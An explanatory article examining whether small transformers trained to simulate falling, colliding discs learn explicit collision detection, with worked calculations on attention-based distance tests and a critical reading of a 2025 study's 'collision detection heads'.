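# Do transformers trained to simulate physics learn explicit collision detection?

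## What is a learned physical simulator, and what is already built into it?

A physical simulator is a program with an update rule, which takes the complete state of a physical system at one moment and returns its complete state a short time later. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015) describes the "physics engines" used in scientific computing, computer graphics and games this way. The simulator computes a trajectory by applying the rule repeatedly, using each result as the next starting point. In a conventional simulator, programmers write the rule from known physical laws. In a learned simulator, a neural network learns some or all of the rule from examples of states and the states that followed them.

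A conventional simulator of colliding objects contains lines of code that check which objects touch. A learned simulator may have no such code. It makes its predictions using many thousands of numerical parameters, and good predictions alone don't show whether some part of the network checks for contact. Whether it makes sense to look for such a part depends on how much of the search for contacts the designers left to the network, and in many learned simulators they left very little.

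### One step of a particle simulator

Granular materials such as sand are a simple case. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) simulated 64 equal discs of diameter 1 and mass 1 in a box 28 wide and 14 high, under a gravitational acceleration of 9.8. The system's state is the position and velocity of each disc, which takes four numbers per disc, or 256 in all.

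To advance this state by one time step, a program finds the pairs of discs that touch, computes a force for each pair, sums the forces on each disc, and updates the disc's velocity and then its position. Collision detection is only the first of these steps and does not include calculating how hard the discs push each other apart.

Finding the pairs in contact can take a lot of computation. Sixty-four discs form 2,016 pairs, but at most 192 of those can be in contact at once, since a disc has room for only six equal discs around it. With 20,000 particles there are about 200 million pairs, nearly all of them far apart. Simulators therefore usually split the search into two phases. The broad phase uses a quick test to discard pairs that cannot be touching. One method lays a grid over the box, with squares one disc diameter wide. Two touching discs must have their centres in the same square or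 in adjacent ones, so the program compares each disc only with the discs in its own square and the eight around it. Another method puts an upright rectangular box around each object and keeps only the pairs whose boxes overlap or nearly do. The remaining pairs are candidates, most of which may not be touching. The narrow phase then runs the exact geometric test on each candidate. For discs, this is a single comparison between the centre distance d and the contact distance D, at which two discs just touch (one diameter, for equal discs). Irregular solids take much more work, because the program has to find the closest points of the two surfaces, the direction in which they face each other and the depth of any penetration.

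Real grains deform slightly where they press together. The damped linear spring model, which Hitchcock and colleagues used, imitates this by letting the discs overlap and treating the overlap as the compression of a spring:

overlap = max(0, D − d)

force = k × overlap + c × (rate at which the overlap grows), for overlapping pairs only

The force acts along the line between the two centres and pushes the discs apart. The spring stiffness k is 1000, and the damping constant c, which takes energy out of the motion so that the pile eventually settles, is 10. Two discs with centres 0.98 apart overlap by 0.02 and repel each other with a spring force of 20, about twice the weight of a disc. A disc resting on top of another sinks in by roughly 0.01 before the spring supports its weight. To predict this system well, a simulator must therefore respond to differences of a hundredth of a diameter in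 a box 28 diameters wide.

The max in the first formula detects contact. It returns zero for every pair that is apart and a positive number, proportional to the spring force, for every pair in contact. A program could apply it to all 2,016 pairs without ever listing the contacts. The damping term starts more abruptly than the spring force. When two discs meet at a relative speed of 1, it jumps from 0 to 10 at the first touch, before they overlap appreciably.

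Write a for the sum of the contact forces on a disc divided by its mass, g for gravity and Δt for the time step. The semi-implicit Euler method, which behaves stably on systems of this kind, then computes

v′ = v + Δt (a + g)

p′ = p + Δt v′

where v and p are the old velocity and position. The second line uses the new velocity where the plain Euler method would use the old one. The same group's earlier study, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Computational Structure in a Neural Network Physics Simulator*, had the same physical constants and a time step of 0.005. By the standard formula for a damped spring, a collision between two free discs then lasts about 14 steps. With steps this short a program has no need to foresee collisions. It computes forces from the positions at the start of the step, and the pairs that matter are the ones that overlap already.

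### Learning the rule from examples

In *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020) combined a learned network with a fixed update procedure. The network takes in the current state and predicts an acceleration for every particle. An Euler integrator then uses these accelerations to calculate new velocities and positions. They generated training trajectories with conventional simulators of water, sand and a viscous substance they called "goop". They then sampled moments from these trajectories at random and adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and true accelerations.

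This kind of training covers one step at a time, but users generally want a rollout, a longer simulation made by repeatedly feeding the network's prediction back in as its next input. Errors compound during a rollout, and after some steps the network receives states unlike any in its training data, on which it may be less accurate. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues countered this by adding a little random noise to the input velocities during training, so that the network also trained on slightly wrong states. They reported rollouts of thousands of steps.

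Hitchcock and colleagues split the work the same way for their discs. Their network outputs the two components of each disc's acceleration a, and the two Euler formulas above, which already include gravity, update its velocity and position. The correct output is therefore zero for a disc in free fall. For a disc in contact with its neighbours or the walls, it is the acceleration they cause. In the 2026 paper, they call resolving collisions the main difficulty of the prediction task. It is nearly the whole task, because the integrator already handles gravity and the motion between collisions.

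### How a transformer handles particles

Their network is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A language model processes a sequence of words or word fragments. Here each disc takes the place of a word, and the discs have no order. A small network first converts each disc's position and velocity into a vector of 128 numbers. This vector, which the layers then update, is the disc's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyses small language models and describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back, so that result stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

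A layer consists of an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention is the only place where information passes from one particle to another, and several attention heads do this side by side. A head works as follows:

1. It multiplies each particle's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the particle a query, a key and a value (three shorter vectors).
2. To update particle i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each particle j that i may draw on. Up to a constant scaling, this is the score s(j).
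3. The softmax function takes the exponential of every score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights, which are positive and sum to one.
4. The head adds up the values in proportion to these weights, passes the sum through one more learned matrix and adds the outcome to i's residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues stress that where an attention head draws information from is separable from what information it moves. The queries and keys, which they call the query-key circuit, determine the source. The values and output matrix, which they call the output-value circuit, determine what is moved.

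The rule that weights sum to one is awkward for particles, because a disc in free fall with nothing near it would still have to spread its full attention over the others. Hitchcock and colleagues therefore added a null position, an extra entry with a key and a value of zero. A zero key gives a score of zero with any query, and the exponential of zero is one, so the weight on a real particle becomes

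weight(j) = exp(s(j)) / (1 + sum of exp(s(m)) over all real particles m)

The null position's value is zero, so it adds nothing to the update. If all 63 other discs have a score of −10, together they receive about 0.3 per cent of the attention, and the null position receives the rest. If one of those scores rises to 5, that disc receives over 99 per cent. A head with a null position can therefore be off for some particles and on for others.

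The MLP processes each particle's residual stream separately. It applies a linear map, then a simple non-linear function, then a second linear map. In these disc simulators the non-linear function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and also appears in the overlap formula. The force between two discs depends on the positions of both, so an attention head has to bring in information about the second disc before any MLP can use it.

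Research on how these networks work internally often uses four terms. A circuit is a set of network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. A probe is a simple model trained to read a chosen quantity, such as the distance to the nearest disc, from the network's internal activations. An ablation removes or neutralises part of the network to see how the output changes. Activation patching copies an internal activation from the network's run on one input into its run on another to test what effect that activation has.

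### What designers supply by hand

Many learned simulators receive information about which objects are close together, which a plain transformer would have to compute. Graph networks, the standard example, represent particles or objects as nodes, connect nodes that might interact with edges, and pass learned messages along those edges. *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics* (2016) already used a graph of objects and relations as input and included rigid-body collision among its test domains.

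In the simulator of Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, every particle has edges to the particles within a fixed "connectivity radius", and an ordinary nearest-neighbour algorithm redraws the edges at each step of a rollout. One version of the network also receives, on each edge, the displacement between the two particles and its length. It never has to search for neighbours or subtract one position from another. It does have to learn how particles act on each other at each distance, and for discs like those above this would include the distance at which the force sets in. That is still a narrow phase of a sort, though a small one, a threshold on a number that the designers have already computed. (The radius itself marks local interaction in general, in water as much as in sand, and is no contact distance.)

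*Graph network for learning bi-directional physics* (2021) justifies such designs on the grounds that the graph structure builds in a bias against dependence on distant particles. Another reason is to save computation. In the largest of the 2020 datasets, a simulation of sand, a scene held up to about 20,000 particles, and comparing every pair at every step would be wasteful because so few pairs interact.

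*Learning Deformable Body Interactions With Adaptive Spatial Tokenization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to simulate soft bodies, each represented as a mesh of connected points. Earlier methods link mesh points of different bodies whenever they come close, and on large meshes, managing these links becomes the computational bottleneck. Wang and colleagues replaced the links with attention, but their program still groups nearby points before attention is applied. It divides space into cells and pools the mesh points in each cell, so that points in the same cell count as interacting. They compare choosing the cell size to choosing the radius within which earlier methods link points. The use of a transformer in a simulator therefore doesn't show that the network finds contacts for itself.

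*RiCo* (Ouyang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) gives its network much more information. It simulates rigid bodies as sets of surface points. A broad-phase query compares the objects' bounding boxes and keeps the pairs that lie within a set contact radius of each other. For each surface point, the program then picks a limited number of the nearest candidates within the same radius, drawn from the remaining objects and the fixed surroundings. The network receives 14 numbers about each candidate, including the direction to it, its relative motion, the friction and bounciness of its surface, and an estimated signed distance, which is negative when the point has passed through the other surface. The network receives no contact information for a point with no candidate in range.

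In RiCo, even the weights a point gives its candidates have a prescribed form. They fall off exponentially with distance, and training adjusts only how steeply. The transformer then runs separately within each object to work out how contacts at different places combine to shift and turn it. No attention head attends to another object, so none has to pick out contact partners. (RigidFormer, another 2026 simulator that Ouyang and colleagues compare with RiCo, does use attention between whole objects.) On a standard set of simulated scenes, Ouyang and colleagues report position errors after 100 frames 31 to 35 per cent below those of competing simulators. This result gives designers little reason to leave the contact search to the network, although the improvement cannot be credited to that search alone because RiCo differs from its competitors in several ways.

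*FlashNeRD* (Ataei, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) leaves collision detection for robots entirely to conventional code. Its simulator, from NVIDIA, runs an analytical detector again at every predicted state. Each detected contact becomes a row of numbers giving the bodies involved, where they meet, the direction of the surface, the signed gap and the relative velocity. The network compresses these rows, however many there are, into a fixed number of summary vectors and predicts the robot's next state from them. Attention in this model runs over recent moments in time, not over objects.

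Ataei and colleagues explain that contact is hard to learn because its forces are stiff and discontinuous. Their system, FlashNeRD, and its predecessor, NeRD, avoid much of this difficulty in the same way, although NeRD accepts contacts only at predefined points on the robot. When the robot handles movable objects, FlashNeRD leaves even more of the physics to conventional code. The network predicts how the robot would move without contact, and a conventional solver computes the contact forces. Looking for a learned collision detector in such a network would be pointless, since the detector is a separate program whose code anyone can inspect.

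The disc simulators of Hitchcock and colleagues have much less built in. Their transformer receives each disc's velocity and its position in box coordinates, with no neighbour list or distances between discs, and each disc can attend to any other at any distance. If the network singles out touching pairs, it does so through learned queries and keys. The 2025 study, which reported attention heads that concentrate on touching discs, used the same arrangement. Walls are handled differently. The designers lined them with virtual points, and a hand-written rule adds only the points within a fixed radius (two disc diameters in 2025) to each disc's initial vector. This rule does the broad phase of collision detection for walls. The network has to find touching discs among all 2,016 pairs by itself, so the question of whether it has learned to detect collisions applies only to contacts between discs.

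## What would explicit collision detection look like inside a transformer?

The statement that a network "detects collisions" can mean at least four things. Each claim below includes the ones above it and needs more evidence:

1. The network holds information about contact. A disc's residual stream differs, in a way that someone could read off, according to whether the disc touches another.
2. Some part of the network computes a test for contact, a quantity that switches from one value to another as two discs pass the contact distance.
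3. The predicted acceleration depends on that test.
4. The test works the same way in every part of the box, at every speed and however crowded the discs are.

Any network that predicts well almost has to satisfy the claim about information. Before the first attention layer, a disc's vector contains nothing about other discs. After the last layer, a linear map turns this vector into the predicted acceleration, which should be zero in free fall and usually nonzero in contact. To predict accurately, the network must therefore distinguish the two cases in the final vector, except when the contact forces cancel, as when a disc is squeezed equally from both sides. So if we already know the predictions are accurate, we learn little more from a probe that reads contact from the last layer.

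A collision test has to be more specific than a measure of nearness, because touching discs usually overlap very little. A disc resting on another overlaps it by only about 0.01 (9.8/1000), and two free discs that meet at a relative speed of 1 overlap by at most about 0.016. The overlap grows in proportion to the impact speed, but in a settled pile it is mostly around a hundredth of a diameter. A useful test therefore has to separate a distance of 0.99 from one of 1.01. A quantity that rises gradually as the distance falls from 1.15 to 0.85 measures only nearness.

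A head can compute a clean collision test and write the result to the residual stream without any later layer using it. Finding such a test therefore doesn't show that the output depends on it.

Explicit collision detection should also work the same way throughout the box, because the contact distance is always one diameter and a conventional program applies the same comparison to every pair. A network that receives absolute positions could instead learn a different response for each region. In 2025, Hitchcock and colleagues found some heads that picked out touching discs only low in the box, or only once the discs had settled.

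### Distance as a dot product

A head's query comes from one disc alone and its key from the other, whereas the distance between the discs depends on both. The squared distance nevertheless splits into suitable pieces. For a disc at position p and another at position q,

d² = |p|² − 2 p·q + |q|²

where |p|² is the squared distance of p from the origin. A head can therefore produce the score

b(D² − d²) = b(D² − |p|²) × 1 + 2b p·q + b × (−|q|²)

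The right-hand side is the dot product of the query (b(D² − |p|²), 2b p, b) and the key (1, q, −|q|²). The query is a linear function of (p, |p|², 1) and the key is a linear function of (q, |q|², 1), so the head's learned matrices can produce both if each disc's vector contains these features for its own position. In two dimensions, the query and key need four numbers each. In the disc simulators, eight heads share 128 dimensions, which gives each head 16 if the dimensions are split equally, as is usual.

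The identity is well known in network design. *Geometric Algebra Transformer* (2023) describes a network for three-dimensional data that extends the queries and keys with non-linear features, so that part of the score is proportional to the negative squared distance. A follow-up by de Haan, Cohen and Brehmer, *Euclidean, Projective, Conformal* (2023), gives nearly the same query and key as above, without the threshold D².

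The threshold only works because of the null position. The score b(D² − d²) is positive for overlapping discs, zero at the contact distance and negative beyond it, and the null position always has a score of zero. A disc with a single neighbour then gives that neighbour the weight

weight = exp(s) / (1 + exp(s)) = sigmoid(b(D² − d²))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. b sets how steeply the weight changes. Without a null position, the D² term would have no effect, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The head could still favour nearer discs, but it could not apply a fixed cut-off, so a disc's only neighbour would receive an attention weight of 1 even if it were ten diameters away.

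This shows that a head can compute a contact test if it has the right features, but not that any trained model does so.

### Where the squares could come from

The disc simulators receive p as an input, but the network has to construct |p|² or a substitute for it. Ellmen, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance*, found that a standard transformer already contains a mechanism for this. Many transformers, including the disc simulators, apply layer normalisation before attention, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This gives all vectors the same length, so the dot product of two vectors equals a constant minus half the squared distance between them. For a single coordinate x, embedded as (x, −x, 1, −1), they showed that the dot product for two points after layer normalisation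 is approximately 4 − 2(x₁ − x₂)² when the coordinates are small.

They then trained small transformers to reproduce an attention pattern on sets of five random points. The target was exp(−d^p), where d is distance and p ranged from 0.5 to 4. The error was lowest at p = 2, as the derivation predicts. Heads needed n + 2 dimensions to measure distance well in n-dimensional space, which matches the count of four dimensions for discs in a plane.

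The same team also trained a transformer to fill in missing amino acids in proteins, with the coordinates of each amino acid as an extra input. Although the task did not require the model to compute distances, attention in the early layers fell off with distance along a roughly Gaussian curve, exp(−constant × d²). So training can produce distance-based attention without anyone building it in. The curve was smooth, with no cut-off, but this is weak evidence about whether a model trained on colliding discs would learn a cut-off. The protein task has no sharp threshold like the discs' contact distance, and Ellmen and colleagues averaged the attention over all heads in a layer, which would blur a threshold in any one of them.

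### How sharp the test has to be

The table gives the weight on a lone neighbour for D = 1 and two values of b, next to the true spring force.

| Distance d | Spring force | Weight, b = 10 | Weight, b = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 1.20 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A head with b = 10 barely distinguishes a disc resting on its neighbour from one hovering a hundredth of a diameter above it. The drop from 95 to 5 per cent spans a range of distances about 3/b wide, which is 0.3 for this head. Narrowing it to 0.02 takes a b of about 150. The head would still look like a contact detector on a plot that joins each pair of discs with a line as dark as the attention weight. The lines would join discs that touch or nearly touch, and pairs more than 1.2 apart would have no visible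 line.

Even then the test is imperfect. A disc resting between two others presses on each with a force of only 5.7 and overlaps each by about 0.006. At that distance, the weight for a single neighbour is 0.84.

A large b is hard to reach with raw coordinates. In the far corner of a box 28 wide and 14 high, measured from the opposite corner, |p|² is 980 and b|p|² is 147,000. Terms of this size have to cancel to leave a score of about 3 for a resting contact, which is one part in 50,000. 32-bit arithmetic is precise enough, because its rounding steps near 147,000 are about 0.016. In the 16-bit format bfloat16 the steps are 1,024, so the score would be lost to rounding. Measuring positions from the centre of the box reduces the largest terms to about 37,000. One of the networks built by de Haan and colleagues did need 32-bit precision, but they attributed this to poor control over the size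 of its features and did not mention cancellation.

Error in the squares is a bigger problem than rounding. In the 2025 simulator, the small network that embeds each disc has 128 ReLU units, each of which can put one bend in an otherwise straight graph. Even if the network used all of them to approximate |p|² with straight segments, the result would be wrong by up to 0.026, by a rough calculation. The errors for two discs can add up, so the distance at which the head switches would vary by as much as 0.026 across the box. That is more than the overlap of a resting disc, so a head built this way would not satisfy the claim about generality.

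Layer normalisation alone doesn't remove the difficulty. With the simple embedding that Ellmen and colleagues analysed, distances appear shorter towards the edges. To keep the error at the side walls to 1 per cent, the network would have to shrink the coordinates about 140-fold and then multiply the dot product by more than a million to restore b = 150.

A different position code would avoid most of this. Ellmen and colleagues also considered sines and cosines, which resemble the codes that language models use for word order. After layer normalisation, the dot product of (sin x, −sin x, cos x, −cos x) for two points is exactly 4 cos(x₁ − x₂). This depends only on the difference between the positions, so the test would be equally sharp at the wall and in the middle. With x in disc diameters, b = 150 then needs terms of only about 300 for each coordinate. However, the wave repeats, so a disc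 6.3 diameters to the side would appear to be in the same place. Combining waves of several lengths would rule out such false matches. The disc simulators learn their own embedding, so they could in principle learn a code of this kind.

### Several neighbours at once

So far the disc has had only one neighbour, but a disc in a pile usually has several. Their contact forces add up, whereas an attention head outputs a weighted average of the neighbours' values and the null position's value, which is zero.

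If two neighbours each have a score of 3, each receives a weight of 0.49, where a lone neighbour would receive 0.95. If each neighbour's value somehow contained the force it exerts, the head would deliver only about half the force needed to support a disc at rest on two others. The disc would sink through the pile, because the upward acceleration would be roughly 4.9 against a gravitational pull of 9.8. Averaging is a bigger problem if the values contain positions instead, because the average position of two discs that touch a third from the left and from the right is the third disc's own centre.

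A sharper test makes this worse. With b = 150, two neighbours that overlap the disc by 0.02 and 0.005 get scores of 5.9 and 1.5. The softmax gives them weights of 98.6 and 1.2 per cent, although the shallower contact supplies a fifth of the total spring force. With b = 10, the weights are 41 and 31 per cent, so both neighbours get substantial weight, but the cut-off is blurred. A single head of this form can't both apply a sharp cut-off and weight every contact in proportion to its force.

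The other parts of the network could make up for this in several ways, such as dividing the neighbours among heads. Elhage and colleagues point out that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs add, so contacts picked up by different heads are summed. Equal discs touching the same disc lie at least about 60 degrees apart, so a head responsible for a sixth of the circle would rarely have to handle two contacts at once. Six such heads would cover the circle, and the disc simulators have eight heads per layer.

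Heads can specialise by direction. *DiScoFormer* (2025) trains a transformer to estimate probability densities from sets of points, and plots the attention of the eight heads in the first layer. Three heads concentrated on points at close and middle range, one on distant points and four on particular directions. The score derived above needs only one more term, linear in position, to give a head a preferred direction. This term shifts the round patch of space the head attends to off to one side of the disc. The shifted patch no longer matches the contact circle, so another part of the network would have to supply the exact threshold.

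The MLP could also undo the averaging. If every disc's value contains the same constant, the MLP can recover T, the total weight on real discs, from the head's output. Dividing the output by 1 − T turns the average back into a sum in which each neighbour counts in proportion to exp(score). This is practical only while T is well below 1. If each neighbour has a score of 3, T is 0.953, 0.976 and 0.984 for one, two and three neighbours, and small errors would hide the differences. With a score of −3, the totals are 0.047, 0.091 and 0.130, which are almost proportional to the number of neighbours. A head that keeps its weights on real discs small therefore nearly sums their values, and large values can make up for the small weights. But its weights are then roughly exp(score), a smooth Gaussian in distance that doesn't level off at contact, and its attention plot would look nearly empty.

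### Other ways to predict the same motion

These calculations suggest three alternatives to the idea that an attention head tests for contact. All three could produce accurate predictions, and at least two could produce attention plots that resemble collision detection.

**The head selects near discs and the MLP tests for contact.** This is the division of labour between the broad and narrow phases of a conventional program. The soft head with b = 10 is well suited to it. For a lone neighbour near the contact distance, T exceeds one half by about five times the overlap. An MLP can subtract one half, apply the ReLU and multiply by 200:

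200 × max(0, T − ½)

This gives a force of 9.9 at an overlap of 0.01, where the true spring force is 10, and 19.5 at an overlap of 0.02, where the true force is 20. The blurred weights therefore contain enough information to compute the force almost exactly, even though they looked too blurred to detect anything. The sharp head is less useful for computing the force because its weight is already above 0.99 at an overlap of 0.02 and hardly changes at deeper overlaps. A network that computes the force from the blurred weights does have an explicit contact test, but the test is outside the attention head.

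The scheme also breaks down when there is more than one neighbour nearby. Two neighbours at a distance of 1.01, neither touching, together produce a T of 0.62, the same as a single neighbour with an overlap of 0.025. A network that relied on this calculation alone would predict a strong push where there is none. It would need some correction for crowding to satisfy the claim about generality.

**The network may compute a smooth force that depends on distance and never test for contact.** For example, a repulsion that doubles with every hundredth of a diameter as two discs approach can match the correct force at overlaps of both 0.01, where it is 10, and 0.02. The true force is zero when the discs are apart, but this repulsion is 2.5 at a gap of 0.01 and about 0.16 at a gap of 0.05. Training on single steps penalises the error lightly, because an error of 2.5 in the acceleration changes the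 predicted velocity by only 0.0125 after one step of 0.005, and the position by 0.00006. The doubling force is far too strong at deep overlaps, but a network could learn a curve that follows the spring there and remains smooth around the contact distance. The damping force is harder to imitate because it starts abruptly at first touch, which gives the network some reason to learn a real switch. There is no strict boundary between a smooth force and a contact test, since a smooth curve becomes a switch as it steepens. The overlap of a resting disc, about 0.01, is a reasonable yardstick for how steep the curve must be to count as a switch.

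**The network uses rules that hold only in certain regions or states.** When a disc is at rest in the settled pile, its contact acceleration is always 9.8 upwards, however many discs it touches, because the contact forces must balance its weight. A network could therefore predict settled discs correctly by outputting 9.8 upwards for any slow disc low in the box, without using any information about its neighbours. Training would reinforce this rule, because each simulation runs for 1,024 steps and the discs have generally stopped moving by the end. But if the disc underneath were removed, the rule would still give 9.8 upwards, and the network would wrongly predict that the upper disc stays in the air.

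## What did researchers find in the attention heads of a particle simulator?

In a 2025 study presented at XAI4Science, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Hitchcock and colleagues examined which discs each attention head in their trained disc simulators attends to. Nearly a third of the heads concentrate on discs that touch or almost touch, at least in some circumstances, and the team called them "collision detection heads". The study gives good evidence for this attention pattern, but much weaker evidence that the heads detect contact rather than just nearness. It does not show whether the simulators' predictions depend on these heads.

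### How the team trained the networks and scored the heads

The researchers trained the same network five times. Each copy has four layers of eight heads, for a total of 160 heads across the five copies. These are very small transformers. The 2026 simulator by Hitchcock and colleagues, which has the same number of layers and heads, has about 433,000 parameters.

Each training simulation began with the discs at random positions, moving in random directions at roughly one diameter per second, and ran for 1,024 steps, or 5.12 seconds. The team shuffled examples from different simulations together and never repeated one. Each network trained for 64,000 training steps with 64 examples per step, for a total of about 4.1 million examples, equivalent to 4,000 complete simulations.

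To sort the heads, the team defined a collision detection score, which is the average attention a head gives to discs within a small fixed radius R of the disc it is updating:

score = average over discs i of (sum of weight(i, j) over all discs j within R of i)

Here weight(i, j) is the attention weight on disc j when the head updates disc i. The score ranges from 0, for a head that never attends to nearby discs, to 1, for a head that attends only to nearby discs. The network prevents discs from attending to themselves, since otherwise a head could score 1 by attending only to the disc it was updating.

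The team also drew the attention weights as lines between discs. They judged that these pictures match the scores and clearly show when a head is detecting collisions.

### Fifty heads out of 160

By the end of training, the scores had separated into two large clusters, one near 0.95 and one near zero, and several smaller clusters between about 0.3 and 0.8. Hitchcock and colleagues call the heads near 0.95 "true" collision detection heads. They call the heads in the smaller clusters "partial" because these pick out touching discs only under certain conditions. All five networks developed both true and partial heads, and none did so in its first layer.

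The team published the number of heads in each layer as a bar chart. They also listed individual heads in a table of fits to the heads' training curves, which names 44 different collision detection heads, true and partial together. Counted by training run and layer, they are distributed as follows:

| Run | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
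| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| All | 0 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 44 |

Six more collision detection heads had training curves that did not follow the usual pattern, and the table of fits appears to leave them out. They bring the total to 50, or about ten per network. Four of the six are in one layer of one run, probably the second layer of run 4, where the count above is zero.

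The pattern appeared in all five runs, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. One possible explanation for the empty first layer is that its MLP has to build a better code for position before any head can single out close neighbours. Heads in that layer work directly on the initial vectors, which, by the rough estimate given earlier, may represent squared positions too coarsely for a sharp contact test. The team did not test this explanation. Transformers don't always need such a step to attend by distance, since the protein transformer that Ellmen and colleagues studied did so in its early layers.

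Ten heads per network is also far more than a single contact test would need. The heads might divide a crowded disc's neighbours among them, for instance by direction, which would avoid the averaging problem. They might instead duplicate each other, or move different information about the same neighbours. The study covers only the attention weights, and telling these possibilities apart would also require looking at the values the heads carry.

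### A high score does not require a contact test

Hitchcock and colleagues say the heads give most of their attention to particles "at or near the point of collision". Their score doesn't distinguish "at" from "near". It adds up all the attention inside the radius, so a disc 0.99 away counts as much as one 1.01 away if both are in range. They call the radius small but don't state its value.

They also don't explain how the score treats a disc with no other disc in range. A contact detector should give such a disc's attention to the null position, so the disc would add nothing to the score. Many discs are in this state early in each simulation, because a disc starting at a random height takes about a second to fall to the bottom, a fifth of the simulated time. A rough calculation from the discs' density and speeds suggests that each falling disc touches another only about 5 per cent of the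 time. A head that attended only to touching discs would therefore average at most about 0.8, even if every disc touched something continuously after landing, but the actual heads score about 0.95.

If these heads do switch off in free fall, the published score cannot be a plain average over all discs that uses a neighbour radius close to the contact distance. The team may have left out discs with no neighbour in range, or divided the attention on nearby discs by the total attention on real discs. Alternatively, the radius may be wider, and the heads may attend to discs that are close but not touching.

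An invented example shows how the choice affects the result. Suppose that, of ten discs, six each touch one neighbour at a distance of 0.99, one has a neighbour at 1.05 that it doesn't touch, and three have no other disc within two diameters. The scoring radius is 1.1. The table uses the distance-based score derived earlier to compare three hypothetical heads. The first two test for contact, one sharply (b = 150) and one gradually (b = 10). The third switches as sharply as the first, but at a distance of 1.5, so it attends to any disc within that distance, touching or not.

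| Hypothetical head | Average over all ten discs | Average over the seven discs with a neighbour in range | Share of attention on real discs, same seven discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp contact test | 0.57 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Gradual contact test | 0.36 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Nearness only, switching at 1.5 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The head that ignores contact scores highest on both averages because it also attends to the near miss, which the sharp contact test correctly rejects. Reducing the radius to exactly one diameter would narrow the gap but not reverse it. All three heads score perfectly when the score is a share of the attention on real discs. The gradual head would count as partial on either average, even though an MLP could use that head's weights to compute the spring force from a lone neighbour.

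No version of the score can separate contact from nearness unless near misses are common in the data, and they probably are not. Ignoring collisions on the way down, every disc reaches the bottom of the box within about two seconds, so at least the last three fifths of each simulation shows a pile or discs bouncing just above one. In a pile, a disc's closest neighbours are mostly touching it, because they support it or rest on it. Some discs lie side by side with a small gap between them, and those pairs could show whether a head responds to contact or to nearness, but they have little effect on a single average.

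The group's descriptions don't make it entirely clear how settled the training states are. In 2025 they wrote that the discs have generally stopped moving after 1,024 steps. In 2026, Hitchcock and colleagues simulated the same period, 5.12 seconds, and explained that it was short enough to avoid a large number of static states. Both can be true if the discs spend most of the period in a loose, shifting pile and come to rest only near the end. A shifting pile poses much the same problem for the score as a static one, because most of the close discs in it are touching or about to touch.

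### Partial heads and the test with one moving disc

Hitchcock and colleagues show the attention of three example heads, with the discs in free fall and with them nearly settled. A true head, with a score of 0.95, mostly links touching discs in both situations. A partial head, with a score of 0.78, seems to do so only when the discs have nearly settled. The third head, with a score of 0.02, doesn't do so in either situation. The true and partial heads come from the same layer of the same network.

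The partial head's score is also a clue to the makeup of the data. If this head treats settled discs just as the true head does and ignores touching discs that are still moving, settled discs must supply about four fifths of the true head's score (0.78 divided by 0.95). Touching discs that are still moving would supply the remaining fifth, and collisions in flight, which are brief, would supply even less.

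A head that works only on settled discs does not apply a general contact test. Each disc's vector contains its velocity, so the head could be matching slow discs with other slow discs nearby. The network could be using this head to treat the settled pile as a special case. The head could equally be one of several that together cover all the situations in which discs touch. The attention pictures don't show which role it has.

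The team went a step further with the same three heads. They took a fixed arrangement of discs, moved one disc to different places and plotted only that disc's attention. This is better evidence than a score averaged over the training data, because the other discs stay where they were while the distances to the moved disc change. If attention shifts to whichever disc the moved disc now touches, then its position affects the weights, and the head cannot simply be responding to how settled the rest of the pile is. (The captions give the partial head and the non-detecting head the same label, so at least one label must be wrong.)

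The plots show attention on a colour scale from 0 to 1, but the team do not report the distance at which it switches on. Attention that switches on at 1.00 diameters would support the claim that the head computes a contact test. If it switches on at 1.20, the head is selecting nearby discs, and the exact test happens in a later part of the network. The two distances would be hard to tell apart by eye in a picture of a box 28 diameters wide.

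Even the true heads all show some behaviour that doesn't look like collision detection, often for discs near the top of the system, and the team could not explain it. In the example with the score of 0.95, it affects a small group of discs there. Training may have put little pressure on the heads to work correctly in that region, because discs are high in the box only early in each simulation, and most of those discs touch nothing. Or the learned position code may be less accurate near the top. Nobody has tested either explanation.

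If a head attends to a disc that isn't touching, and the rest of the network uses attention as a signal of contact, the prediction will include a force that shouldn't exist. To predict accurately in that case, another part of the network has to cancel the force, or the head's output has to go unused. Accurate predictions near the top of the system would therefore suggest that these heads' attention weights are at most one input to the contact calculation. The published results don't break down errors by region, so it is unclear how accurate the predictions there are.

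### What the energy check can rule out

To check that the five networks had learned something about the real physics, Hitchcock and colleagues ran each one as a simulator for 1,000 steps. They judged the motion qualitatively correct. They also compared the total energy (kinetic, gravitational and stored in compressed contacts) at every step with that of the conventional simulator, averaging over different starting states. The learned simulations remained stable, without the unrealistic gains in energy that accumulated errors can cause, and on average their energy changed much as it did in the conventional simulator.

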